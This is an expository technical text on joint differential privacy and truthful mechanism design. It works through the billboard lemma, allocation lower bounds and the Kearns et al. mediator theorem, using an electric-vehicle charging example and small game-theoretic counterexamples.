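Even under an exactly truthful mechanism, people who mind disclosure can be better off lying. Xiao gives an example in which an agency chooses a hospital site by the noisy median and also publishes the noisy counts for others to use. The whole output is private, and the choice of site alone gives no one a reason to lie. If everyone except one person lives at 0, her report almost never moves the median, and her gain from honesty shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The published counts still reveal something about her, which in Xiao's model harms her by at least order ε, however many people there are. In a large enough population, she therefore does better to report 0 wherever she lives.

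Researchers disagree about how to measure this loss of privacy. Xiao originally used mutual information, the average amount that the outcome reveals about an agent's type, given the agent's strategy. Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design*, object with an example in which Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and he is equally likely to prefer either. By Xiao's measure, Bob loses one bit of privacy if he answers honestly and none if he tosses a coin. But Alice is equally likely to hear either answer in both cases, and she may not know which strategy he used.

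Chen, Chong and colleagues bound the privacy cost of each outcome separately. An outcome's cost to an agent is small if its probability would have been nearly the same whatever the agent reported. Formally, the cost is at most $F(x)$, where $x$ is the largest ratio between those probabilities and $F(x)$ tends to 0 as $x$ tends to 1. Under standard differential privacy with δ = 0, the cost of any outcome is at most $F(e^{\varepsilon})$.

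In the noisy election, a voter therefore does best to be honest if her favourite's victory is worth at least $2F(e^{\varepsilon})$ to her, which is the most that honesty can harm her through lost privacy. If the victory is worth 1 to her and the privacy harm from an outcome is at most 5ε, then ε = 0.1 is small enough. On average, the noise leaves fewer than ten additional voters with the candidate they did not want, whatever the size of the electorate.

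This result depends on measuring the privacy harm separately for each outcome. When two thirds of voters prefer one candidate, a single vote has an exponentially small chance of changing the winner. Chen, Chong and colleagues note that if voting honestly could still cause a fixed privacy harm of ε, then ε would have to be close to $1/n$, and the noise would be about as large as the electorate.

The same reasoning applies to the median on a finite set of sites, if the mechanism publishes only the chosen site. A lie that changes the site moves it at least one place further away, so truthful reporting is best if neighbouring sites are at least $2F(e^{\varepsilon})$ apart. For general decisions with payments, Chen, Chong and colleagues run VCG on noisy totals and publish payment information only about outcomes that came close to winning. This is much more demanding. With three outcomes, values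 in whole dollars up to 10 and a privacy cost of at most ε dollars, their condition requires ε of about 0.008, and the noise on each total has a scale of about 3,800 dollars. Neither figure depends on the number of agents, so the method could still suit a large city.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky assume less about privacy costs, only that an agent knows an upper limit on her overall cost. But they need a designer who can reward honesty directly. In a poll about two magazines, for example, each respondent could receive a copy of the one she names. They also adapt the punishment lottery so that a liar's loss outweighs her combined gain from the decision and in privacy. No design can satisfy people who put unlimited value on privacy, so they set a ceiling on how much a person can value it and still do best by being honest. People above the ceiling still get differential privacy. This protection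 extends to how much they value privacy, since that may suggest they have something to hide. The ceiling rises with the population, and in a large population almost everyone falls below it, provided that extreme valuations are rare.

In all these models, the designer must know roughly how much people mind disclosure before choosing ε. Misjudging this for some people does limited damage in the mechanisms of Chen, Chong and colleagues, because truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for everyone else. But the models include only what an agent's own report reveals. If everyone knows that the people in a village all vote the same way, the result reveals each villager's preference even if she doesn't vote, and no choice of ε accounts for that.

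### One outcome for everyone

These fixes work best when one decision applies to everybody, such as a price, a winner or a site, and when the designer can charge people or limit what they do. In the election and median examples, the designer needs neither power, because a lie can only move the result away from what the liar wants.

Assigning a different item to each agent is much harder. Huang and Kannan prove that when $n$ agents each receive one of $n$ items, any differentially private mechanism whose total value stays within $n/10$ of the best possible needs an ε of order $\ln n$, whether or not it is truthful. At ε = ln 1,000, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1,000, which is hardly a limit. Payments cannot help, because a good assignment has to depend heavily on what each agent says it wants, and the privacy requirement restricts that dependence.

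Two of the constructions already relax that requirement for the agent's own part of the result. When the seller in the pricing example punishes, a buyer's announcement affects only what she herself may do. When each agent sees only her own bill, Huang and Kannan's noise hides her report from the other agents.

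## Joint differential privacy: what is promised about everyone else's output

In 2013, Kearns and colleagues formalized the idea of exempting an agent's own part of the result. They were designing a *mediator*, a mechanism that collects reports and can only suggest actions. A navigation app is a mediator if it asks drivers where they are going and suggests a route to each, which they can ignore. Kearns and colleagues wanted one driver's report to have little influence on the advice everyone else gets. Standard differential privacy would also limit the report's influence on the driver's own advice, which would make that advice useless.

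### The two definitions side by side

The standard definition compares the probabilities of events about the whole list of outputs, $M(r)$. Write $M_j(r)$ for agent $j$'s output, and $M(r)_{-i}$ for the list without agent $i$'s output. The mechanism satisfies *joint differential privacy* if the same inequality holds for this shorter list:

$$\Pr[M(r_i, r_{-i})_{-i} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(r_i', r_{-i})_{-i} \in S] + \delta.$$

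| Symbol | Standard definition | Joint definition |
|---|---|---|
| $r_i$, $r_i'$ | any two reports by agent $i$ | the same |
| $r_{-i}$ | any reports by the others, equal on both sides | the same |
| $S$ | any set of lists of $n$ outputs | any set of lists of $n-1$ outputs, with $i$'s missing |
| ε, δ | limits on the influence of $i$'s report on all outputs | limits on its influence on the others' outputs |

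As in the standard definition, the inequality must hold for every agent $i$. It omits only the output of the agent whose report changes, so each agent's output is still protected against changes in anyone else's report. Owner 17's slot may depend in any way on her own request, but only slightly on owner 18's. Kearns and colleagues also count not taking part as a possible report, so the inequality limits how much an agent's absence can change the others' outputs.

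Suppose the other 999 car owners think owner 17 is equally likely to have asked for evening or night. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, nothing they receive can move either probability outside the range 47.5% to 52.5%.

### Why an agent's own advice has to be exempt

A mediator tries to recommend actions that form an equilibrium, so each agent's recommended action should be a best response, or close to one. The best response depends heavily on the agent's type. In the traffic game that Kearns and colleagues use as an example, a driver's type is her starting point and destination, and only routes between the two are useful to her. Anyone who sees her recommended route therefore learns her type.

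Suppose there are ten possible destinations, and the app should send each driver to the right one with probability at least $p$. Under standard differential privacy with δ = 0, each of the nine other destinations must then keep a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}p$ whatever she reports. The ten probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

$$p\,(1 + 9e^{-\varepsilon}) \le 1.$$

At ε = 0.1 this makes $p$ at most 10.9%, hardly better than picking a destination out of a hat.

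Two papers on other problems use the joint definition to avoid the same obstacle. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) study how to distribute aid to people in need. They point out that under the standard definition, the aid a person gets could hardly depend on how badly off that person is. In *Truthful Linear Regression*, Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2018) study how to pay people for honest data. A payment that satisfied standard privacy would stay roughly the same whatever its recipient reported, so it could not reward honesty.

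### The standard guarantee implies the joint one

A mechanism that satisfies the standard definition also satisfies the joint one, with the same ε and δ, because discarding agent $i$'s output is a form of post-processing. For any event $S$ about the others' outputs, let $S^+$ be the set of full results that give a list in $S$ when agent $i$'s output is removed. Then $M(r)_{-i}$ is in $S$ exactly when $M(r)$ is in $S^+$, so the standard inequality for $S^+$ is the joint inequality for $S$.

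A mechanism can satisfy the joint definition without satisfying the standard one. Suppose again that the surcharge is 0.4 whatever people ask for and that the operator honours every request, with enough chargers for everyone at either time. If owner 17 switches her request from evening to night, only her own slot changes. The two probabilities in the joint inequality are therefore equal for every $S$, and the mechanism satisfies the joint definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But the probability that owner 17 gets an evening slot falls from 1 to 0, so for any finite ε the mechanism satisfies the standard definition only if δ is 1.

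*Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this difference with buyers who each value one of two goods at 1 and the other at 0, where both goods are in unlimited supply. Under standard privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no mechanism can reliably avoid losing about 47.5% of the best possible total value. A jointly private mechanism can avoid any loss by giving each buyer the good she names.

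Kearns and colleagues note that, with this exemption, McSherry and Talwar's argument from privacy to truthfulness no longer works by itself, because an agent's own output may now respond to her report in ways that reward a lie.

### Everyone else, together

A weaker definition applies the inequality to each of the other outputs separately. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) calls this *1-out-of-t differential privacy*, where $t$ is the number of people. It protects an agent against any one other person, but not against people who combine their outputs.

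Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin to send owner 1 to bay A or bay B. It then sends owner 2 to the same bay if owner 3 asked for evening, and to the other bay if owner 3 asked for night. Whatever owner 3 requested, each of the first two owners is equally likely to get either bay, so neither output alone reveals anything about the request, but the two together reveal it with certainty.

A more natural design has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the operator tells every owner how many people asked for evening, and adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 10 to each message. Each message satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1. But together, the other 999 owners know every request except owner 17's, so they only need to find out whether the total is 500 or 501. If they average their messages, most of the noise cancels, and they can guess her request correctly about 87% of the time. By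 composition, the guarantee for all 999 messages together is only ε = 99.9. To bring it back to 0.1, the operator would have to raise the noise in each message to a scale of 9,990. Adding noise once and showing everyone the same number is much better, because the owners then learn nothing more by pooling their messages.

The joint definition rules out both designs at ε = 0.1. Its events $S$ can concern all $n-1$ of the other outputs at once, so it limits anything a group could infer by pooling them. The limit still applies if the group also pools its members' reports, even reports chosen to expose someone, because the inequality holds for every fixed $r_{-i}$. This threat is realistic in the setting of *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues, 2026), where users draw on a shared budget such as the energy in a battery. An attacker can pose as an ordinary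 user, send requests, and infer from the answers how much of the budget earlier users consumed.

### Where the promise lapses

The protection holds even if everyone else colludes, but only as long as the agent's own output stays private. In the extreme case of the network with the fixed surcharge, the joint definition is satisfied with ε = 0, yet a neighbour who sees a car charging at night knows what its owner asked for. Often the agent cannot keep her output private, because acting on it reveals it. For example, other people can see a driver following her recommended route.

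Jacobsen and Kohli worry that receiving an anti-poverty benefit reveals that the recipient is poor, which can cause shame or make peers jealous. In their mechanism, the administrator tells each person separately whether she will get help. That works if the aid is a discreet bank transfer. But if it is a new roof, the neighbours will see it, and joint privacy does not limit what they can conclude from it.

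Joint differential privacy makes no exemption for an output that everybody sees. In the regression problem of Cummings and colleagues, an analyst publishes a statistical estimate and pays each participant privately. The others see the estimate and all payments except agent $i$'s, so the estimate has to meet the standard definition. The same is true of a posted surcharge, because removing owner 17's copy of the price leaves 999 other copies.

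Neither definition protects an agent from the operator, who reads every report. When people don't trust a central operator, Yang and colleagues use *local differential privacy*, in which each user randomises her information before sharing it. If a central operator carries out the same procedure on the users' behalf, the result is also jointly private.

### The billboard lemma

Most mechanisms that satisfy the joint definition follow a recipe that Hsu and colleagues call the *billboard model*. The mechanism computes a signal under standard differential privacy and posts it where everyone can read it. Each agent's output then depends only on the signal and on that agent's own data. Formally, let $B(r)$ be the signal, and let agent $j$'s output be

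$$M_j(r) = f_j(r_j, B(r)),$$

where the functions $f_j$ can be anything. The *billboard lemma* states that if $B$ satisfies standard differential privacy with parameters ε and δ, then $M$ satisfies joint differential privacy with the same parameters.

For the proof, let agent $i$ change its report from $r_i$ to $r_i'$ while the others' reports $r_{-i}$ stay the same. Take any event $S$ about the others' outputs, and let $T$ be the set of signals that lead to it:

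$$T = \{\,b : (f_j(r_j, b))_{j \ne i} \in S\,\}.$$

Only the others' data appear in this formula, so $T$ is the same set before and after the change. The others' outputs are in $S$ exactly when the signal is in $T$. Therefore

$$\Pr[M(r_i, r_{-i})_{-i} \in S] = \Pr[B(r_i, r_{-i}) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[B(r_i', r_{-i}) \in T] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(r_i', r_{-i})_{-i} \in S] + \delta.$$

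The inequality in the middle is the standard guarantee for $B$. The argument would fail if some $f_j$ used agent $i$'s report directly. For example, the lemma would not cover an operator who posted a private surcharge but then gave owner 18 a charger because owner 17 had not asked for it.

Hsu and colleagues prefer billboards to other jointly private mechanisms because a billboard mechanism publishes a single message, so it needs no secure channel for delivering a separate output to each agent. Agents still need a secure way to send in their reports.

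### The charging network with a noisy count

The lemma applies directly to the original charging scheme, in which the surcharge is 0.6 if more than 500 owners ask for evening and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose again that there are enough chargers at either time, and that each car charges only in the slot its owner requested. As before, the operator adds Laplace noise $Z$ of scale 10 to the number of evening requests, so that ε = 0.1. The operator then sets the surcharge from the noisy count and posts it. An owner's output is her slot and her bill, which is the surcharge if she charges in the evening and zero otherwise. Both depend only on her own request and the posted surcharge.

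Suppose 500 other owners ask for evening. If owner 17 does too, the true count is 501, and the surcharge is high whenever $Z$ is above −1:

$$\Pr[Z > -1] = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.1} \approx 0.548.$$

If she asks for night, the true count is 500, and the surcharge is high whenever $Z$ is positive, which has probability one half.

| Event | Owner 17 asks for evening | Owner 17 asks for night |
|---|---|---|
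| Surcharge is high | 54.8% | 50% |
| Surcharge is low | 45.2% | 50% |
| Owner 17 gets an evening slot | 100% | 0% |

The other owners' slots stay the same whichever she chooses, and their bills depend on her request only through the surcharge. The chance of a low surcharge changes by a factor of $0.5/0.452$, or 1.105, which equals the limit $e^{0.1}$. The last row of the table would violate the standard definition at any ε, but the joint definition does not cover it because the slot is her own.

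Away from the cut-off, the same factor makes much less difference. If 550 owners ask for evening, the chance of a low surcharge is 0.34%. With 549 it is 0.37%, so one request changes the probability by about 0.04 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points at the cut-off.

### What a billboard cannot do

Some jointly private mechanisms cannot be reproduced with a billboard. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove this with a problem in which each of $t$ people has an opinion on each of $d$ questions and wants to know the average opinion on only one of them. The choice of question is part of each person's private data. For example, 1,000 people might each like or dislike 100,000 films, and each want to know how popular one particular film is.

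A billboard has to serve everyone without revealing who is interested in what, so it has to carry a usable estimate for most of the 100,000 films, and the noise has to cover all of them. A mechanism with separate outputs can compute just the 1,000 averages that people want, add noise, and send each person her own. A person's choice of film then affects only her own output, which the joint definition permits. The noise has to hide only the effect of her opinions on other people's averages.

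The table gives the squared error that privacy adds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Sampling adds a further error of order $1/t$, or 0.001, in every case.

| What the attacker can see | Error due to privacy | With $t$ = 1,000, $d$ = 100,000, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One other person's output | $1/(\varepsilon^2 t^2)$ | 0.000001 |
| All the other outputs | $1/(\varepsilon^2 t)$ | 0.001 |
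| A billboard | $d/(\varepsilon^2 t^2)$ | 0.1 |

For the last two rows, Aliakbarpour and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. In this example, protection against pooling makes the error due to privacy 1,000 times larger, and requiring a billboard makes it another 100 times larger. The second factor is $d/t$, so it matters when there are many more questions than people. The charging network needs only one number, so a billboard does not increase the error there.

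A billboard does have an advantage over a mechanism that only sends out separate answers, because latecomers can use it too. If a private billboard gives the original participants an average error of α, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a similar person whose data was not used can expect an error of at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$. This bound holds because the billboard would have looked nearly the same if her data had replaced someone else's.

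Aliakbarpour and colleagues observed in 2024 that most jointly private learning algorithms used a billboard, and newer work often does too. In *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025), the public signal is a shared component of a statistical model, and each user fits the personal component to her own data. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) applies the lemma to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. Jacobsen and Kohli's signal is a welfare threshold. Their mechanism counts, with added noise, how many people fall below each welfare level, and sets the threshold low enough that the number of recipients almost certainly stays within the budget. Each person then learns the threshold and whether she is below it. Because of this safety margin, some aid may go unspent.

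### When there is not enough to go round

The charging network example has so far assumed enough chargers for everyone. If chargers are scarce, one owner's request can take a slot from another, and joint privacy limits how much the other owner's output can depend on that request.

Hsu and colleagues use this to show that joint privacy also has limits. In a version of their argument, $s+1$ owners share a station with $s$ chargers free in the evening and $s$ free at night. One owner wants a particular slot, which is worth 1 to her. The other $s$ are spies who all want evening, though it is worth only $1/(4s)$ to each. The best allocation always gives the first owner her slot. Every spy gets an evening slot if she wants night, but one misses out if she wants evening, so the spies can learn what she asked for by comparing their slots.

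Joint privacy requires the spies' slots to look almost the same in both cases, so the mechanism must sometimes choose a worse allocation. The cheapest way is to turn a spy away needlessly, at a cost of $1/(4s)$. Spread over $s+1$ people, this is a loss of order $1/s^2$ each. To keep the average loss per person below α, a mechanism therefore needs a supply $s$ of at least order $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Near Optimal Jointly Private Packing Algorithms via Dual Multiplicative Weight Update*, prove a much stronger bound for agents who want bundles of $m$ different resources. The supply of each resource must be at least of order

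$$\frac{\sqrt{m\ln(1/\delta)}}{\alpha\varepsilon}.$$

With 100 resources, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 1,000 units of each resource, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The paper's algorithm needs only slightly more, so there is little room for improvement.

Yang and colleagues study what happens when users arrive one at a time and the mechanism must decide on each request immediately. They prove that no jointly private algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction

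$$1 - \frac{1-\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

of the best possible reward in every case. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 this is 52.5%, and at ε = 3 it is 95.3%.

A small example leads to the same formula. Suppose the station's battery holds one last charge. The first owner to arrive either needs no charge or is on her way to hospital, in which case the charge is worth 1,000 to her. The second owner values it at 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the second owner gets the charge when the first doesn't need it. With δ = 0, joint privacy requires the second owner to get it with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}p$ even in the emergency, so the first owner's chance of getting it is then at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}p$. Raising $p$ therefore lowers the first owner's maximum chance in an emergency. That maximum equals $p$ when both are $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 52.5% when ε = 0.1.

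The conflict is this severe because a single request decides who gets the last unit. Yang and colleagues also design jointly private algorithms and prove them near-optimal as the number of users grows. Under standard privacy, adding users doesn't help. An algorithm can then guarantee at most a fraction δ of the best reward, because with enough possible actions, the chance of choosing the right one for a given user becomes negligible, as it did for the driver with ten destinations.

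## Why truthfulness also needs a best response

Under joint privacy, an agent who lies can barely influence the others, but the agent's own output can still reward the lie. People often leave out this second point when they summarize joint privacy, and conclude that a liar who can barely influence the others can barely gain. Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, for example, give this as the reason why joint privacy leads to η-truthfulness.

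Suppose the surcharge is 0.4 whatever owners request, there are enough chargers at either time, and each car can charge only in the slot the operator allots. The operator gives every owner the opposite of what she requests. One owner's request affects nobody else's slot or bill, so the scheme satisfies the joint definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But all 1,000 owners do better by lying. An evening owner who asks honestly gets a night slot, worth 0 to her, while one who asks for night gets an evening slot, worth 0.5 after the surcharge. A night owner loses 0.3 if she is honest and nothing if she lies.

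If the operator could only suggest slots, owners would ignore the suggestions. Reporting truthfully would then not hurt them, but the suggestions would be useless. The obvious remedy is to suggest to each owner a best response to what the others are doing, so that the suggestions form an equilibrium.

### Equilibrium without privacy

This remedy is also not enough on its own. Kearns and colleagues showed this in 2013 with a game in which each person in a large group goes to either the beach or the mountains. If a fraction $p$ of them choose the beach, the payoffs are as follows.

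| | At the beach | In the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Beach type | $10p$ | $5(1-p)$ |
| Mountain type | $5p$ | $10(1-p)$ |

Everybody wants company, preferably at her favourite place. "Everyone at the beach" is an equilibrium whatever the types are, because anyone who left for the mountains would be alone there and get almost nothing. "Everyone in the mountains" is an equilibrium for the same reason. The game is also large. With 1,001 people, one person's move changes anyone else's payoff by at most 0.01.

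Suppose a mediator asks people for their types. It sends everyone to the beach if beach types are in the minority and to the mountains otherwise, so its suggestions always form an equilibrium. If 501 mountain types and 500 beach types all report honestly, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain type gets 5. If one mountain type claims to be a beach type, everyone goes to the mountains and she gets 10. Pai and Roth describe the game with this false report. In the 2013 version, she stays out of the scheme instead, which leaves 500 people of each type and has the same effect. Checking people's types would therefore not solve the problem.

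This rule is odd because it sends the majority where they would rather not go, and under the opposite rule nobody could gain by lying. But more natural rules fail too. Under the original surcharge, with its cut-off at 500 requests, honest owners all get the slot that is best for them at the posted price, but one request can move that price by 0.4. Rogers and Roth (2013), in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games*, explain that the equilibrium condition rules out gains only while everyone else's actions stay the same, and a false report can change the actions suggested to everyone else.

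### The theorem

The two conditions are enough when they hold together, as Kearns and colleagues proved in 2015. Let payoffs lie between 0 and $U$. Suppose that a mediator satisfies joint differential privacy with parameters ε and δ. Suppose also that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, its suggestions form an η-approximate Nash equilibrium for the reported types, so that no agent could gain more than η by changing her action alone. If everyone else reports truthfully and follows the suggestions, an agent can gain at most

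$$\eta + U(\varepsilon + \beta + \delta)$$

by lying, by disobeying or by doing both. This holds for every combination of types, so honesty with obedience is an approximate ex-post Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares the agent's payoff with an ideal that she could be sure of reaching only if she saw everyone else's action before choosing her own. Write $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s payoff, given her true type, when she takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. The ideal is

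$$v_i(a_{-i}) = \max_b u_i(b, a_{-i}).$$

Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}$ be the average over the mediator's suggestions when she reports truthfully, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}$ the average when she lies. A liar who receives the suggestion $a_i$ can turn it into any other action $f(a_i)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] &\ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[v_i(a_{-i})] - \eta - U\beta && \text{(equilibrium)}\\
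&\ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[v_i(a_{-i})] - \eta - U(\varepsilon+\beta+\delta) && \text{(joint privacy)}\\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[u_i(f(a_i), a_{-i})] - \eta - U(\varepsilon+\beta+\delta) && \text{(definition of } v_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The equilibrium line holds because the suggested action gives her a payoff within η of the best response's, except when the mediator fails. The mediator fails with probability at most β, and a failure lowers her payoff by at most $U$.

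For the privacy line, note that $v_i$ depends only on the others' actions. Joint privacy therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{lie}}[v_i] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{truth}}[v_i] + U\delta.$$

Since $e^{-\varepsilon}$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ and $v_i$ is at most $U$, telling the truth lowers the average ideal payoff by at most $U(\varepsilon+\delta)$ compared with lying. The last line holds without either premise, because no action gives a higher payoff than the best response.

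Agent $i$'s own output appears only at the two ends of this chain. Joint privacy does not cover that output, and the best response removes it from the comparison.

Each counterexample invalidates one line. The perverse operator's allotment gives an evening owner 0.5 less than her best response would, so the equilibrium line fails unless η is at least 0.5. In the day-out game, one report changes a mountain type's ideal payoff from 5 to 10 with certainty, so the privacy line fails for every finite ε unless δ is large.

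Cummings and colleagues quote a version for payoffs between −1 and 1, with the bound $\eta + 2(2\varepsilon+\beta+\delta)$. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change what anyone gains by deviating, so the 2015 theorem also covers this case, with $U = 2$, and gives the slightly better bound $\eta + 2(\varepsilon+\beta+\delta)$.

### What the proof needs from the others

The privacy line uses the guarantee for all the other outputs together. *Private Pareto Optimal Exchange* (2014) raises the question of whether the weaker definition, which protects each output separately, is also connected with incentives. In general, that definition cannot replace joint privacy here. In the earlier example with two charging bays, owner 3's request decided whether owners 1 and 2 got the same bay. If owner 3 is an evening type and values having the other two in different bays at 1, she gains 1 by asking for night.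 The weaker definition would be enough if her payoff were a sum of separate effects from each other person's output, because her average payoff would then depend only on each output taken alone.

The theorem also assumes that the other agents are honest and obedient, but obedience matters more. If some of them lie but follow their suggestions, then with private values agent $i$ is in the same position as if their reports were true. Her suggestion is still close to a best response to their actions, and the proof holds. If they disobey, their actions are no longer $a_{-i}$, and her suggestion may be a poor response to what they do.

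### The charging network again

In the car owners' case, the cut-off surcharge depends on the count of evening requests plus Laplace noise of scale 10. Because the chargers are unlocked, the operator can only suggest, not enforce, the slot each owner asked for. The theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on types and actions. The surcharge fits this assumption if it is treated as the action of an extra participant who has no stake in the result, so that any action is a best response for that participant.

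An honest owner's suggested slot is her best response at either price, so η and β are 0. The billboard lemma gives joint privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. An evening owner never gets more than 0.7, so her limit is 0.07.

Her best deviation is to lie by asking for night and then disobey by charging in the evening. As before, this gains her at most 0.019, compared with 0.4 when the count has no noise.

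The limit of 0.07 is loose because it uses her whole payoff of 0.7, while her ideal payoff varies only between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the surcharge. Applying the exact limit $R\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ to this range of 0.4 gives 0.020, very close to the true figure. A night owner's ideal payoff is 0 at either price, so she has nothing to gain.

### A lie that buys better advice

A Nash equilibrium can be hard to compute. A *correlated equilibrium*, which is often easier to compute, is a random rule for suggesting actions under which each agent, seeing only her own suggestion, does best to follow it. For example, a driver who sees a green light can infer that the crossing traffic has a red light and will stop, so she does best to go.

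That information can make lying worthwhile. Kearns and colleagues give an example with two people. The first doesn't care where she goes. The second gets ½ for being at the beach instead of the mountains, and may be social or antisocial. A social type gets an extra 1 for being in the same place as the first person, and an antisocial type gets an extra 1 for being in the other place.

The mediator tosses a coin to send the first person to the beach or the mountains. If the second person reports being social, the mediator suggests the beach. If she reports being antisocial, it suggests whichever place the first person is not going to. The first person's suggestion never depends on the second person's report, so joint privacy holds with ε = 0. For either type, following the suggestion is exactly optimal given what it reveals. Yet a social type can gain by deviating:

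| Report by a social type | Follows the suggestion | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Social (true) | 1 | ½ |
| Antisocial (false) | ¼ | 1¼ |

She does worse if she only lies or only disobeys the suggestion. If she does both, she always meets the first person, because her false report gets her a suggestion that reveals where that person is going.

The line of the proof that relies on equilibrium fails here. Her honest suggestion is the best response to what she knows, which is only that the first person is equally likely to be in either place. To get her ideal payoff of 1¼, she would need to know where the first person went. In the theorem's approximate Nash equilibrium, knowing the others' actions would gain her at most a small amount, η.

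Reducing ε cannot help, since it is already 0. A larger crowd doesn't help either. Suppose the same coin sends 1,000 indifferent people to one place, and the second person's extra payoff is the fraction of them she joins or avoids. Each of the 1,000 then affects her payoff by at most 0.001, but the figures in the table stay the same.

### Weak and strong mediators

Kearns and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of mediator. With either kind, people can opt out or ignore the mediator's suggestions. With a *weak* mediator, they can also lie about their types. With a *strong* mediator, anyone who takes part must reveal her true type, because the mediator can verify it.

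For a strong mediator, a correlated equilibrium is enough, and the bound is again $\eta + U(\varepsilon+\beta+\delta)$. Someone who takes part cannot lie, so she can deviate only by disobeying the mediator's suggestion, which the equilibrium condition covers. Someone who stays out must choose an action without a suggestion. The equilibrium condition limits how much she could gain from any fixed action against the others' original suggestions, and joint privacy ensures that her absence barely changes those suggestions.

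When Kearns and colleagues introduced joint privacy, their main theorem was of this kind. They assumed that the mechanism could verify types, and they called removing this assumption an important direction for future work. The assumption is sometimes reasonable. A hospital can test blood groups before matching organ donors with patients, and a firm that misreports its position in a financial market may face legal penalties. Kearns and colleagues also suggest that a navigation device could verify a driver's location. But a driver's type in their traffic example includes her destination, which the device cannot check before she sets off.

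The survey by Pai and Roth describes the same result as if it also covered false reports. Its argument has two steps: privacy ensures that a false report gains little, and disobeying gains little once everyone has reported truthfully. Each step covers only one kind of deviation, so the argument doesn't cover the case in the table above, where the social type gains only by combining the two.

Rogers and Roth designed a weak mediator for traffic games and other congestion games, in which each person's cost depends on how many others use the same roads or facilities. Their mediator can be weak because it computes a Nash equilibrium. Cummings and colleagues extended weak mediators to aggregative games, in which an agent's payoff depends on her own action and a few totals of everyone's actions. In 2015, Kearns and colleagues left open whether weak mediators exist for all large games.

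### When the truth is strictly better

Even when the theorem applies, lying can be the better choice. With unlocked chargers, an evening owner does slightly better by asking for night, whatever the others do. Truthful reporting by all 1,000 owners is therefore only an approximate equilibrium. In one exact equilibrium, all 501 evening owners ask for night and charge in the evening.

For the truth to be strictly better, a lie has to cost the agent something through her own output. Suppose that, whatever the others do, the lie leaves her at least $\ell$ short of her best response. The last line of the proof then improves by $\ell$, and the truth beats the lie by at least

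$$\ell - \eta - U(\varepsilon+\beta+\delta).$$

The loss on her own output must therefore exceed the most she could gain through everyone else's.

As with the straight-line surcharge, locking each charger to the requested slot is enough to make honesty worthwhile. An evening owner who asks for night then loses at least 0.3, so $\ell$ is 0.3. She can gain at most 0.07 through the price, so honesty is better by at least 0.23. At the cut-off, the actual difference is 0.48. For a night owner, $\ell$ is 0.1, and she can gain nothing through the price.

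The main advantage of joint privacy over standard privacy is that the operator can make ε as small as it likes without reducing what people can gain by reporting truthfully. Here $\ell$ stays at 0.3, though the count gets noisier as ε shrinks. Under standard privacy, a smaller ε also reduces that gain.

A mediator that can only make suggestions can't force a liar to follow them. In the worst case, she works out her best response without its help, and $\ell$ is 0. In practice, a liar is often worse off because she gets poor advice. A driver who enters a false destination gets directions to the wrong place, which is a strong reason to be honest if she doesn't know the roads. The reason is much weaker if she can enter the true destination on a second phone.

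Small lies are also harder to discourage than large ones, because the resulting output is nearly as good as the honest one. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026) studies a scheme in which drivers report their preferences as time slots. In its numerical tests, the best lie was always the slot next to the true one. The gain from lying was below 1% of a vehicle's average cost for slots of 15 minutes or less, and below 0.1% for slots of six minutes or less.

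### What remains for a determined liar

A mediator that always suggests an exact equilibrium cannot always remove the incentive to lie. Kearns and colleagues show this with another two-person game. The first person gets 1 for going to her favourite place but loses 0.01 if the second person goes there too. The second person gets 0.01 for joining her and otherwise has no preference. In the only equilibrium, both go to the first person's favourite place. A mediator that always suggests this equilibrium must therefore send the second person to whichever place the first person reports as her favourite. She can gain 0.01 by naming the other place and going to her favourite one alone. To remove this incentive, the mediator would have to suggest something that is only approximately an equilibrium.

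*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) points out that multiplying an agent's payoffs by ten also multiplies her gain from lying by ten, so a fixed limit on that gain could hold for payoffs of any size only if it were zero.

In the 2015 theorem, the bound grows with $U$, which can be large. In the traffic game, the delay on each road is between 0 and 1, and Kearns and colleagues take $U$ to be the number of roads. With 50 roads and ε = 0.1, the term $U\varepsilon$ is 5, equal to the delay on five completely jammed roads. A driver could find it well worth lying to avoid that much delay. The term is small only when ε is far below 1/50. Rogers and Roth use the number of roads on the longest route as the upper limit on a driver's total delay, and this number could be much smaller than the number of roads in the city.

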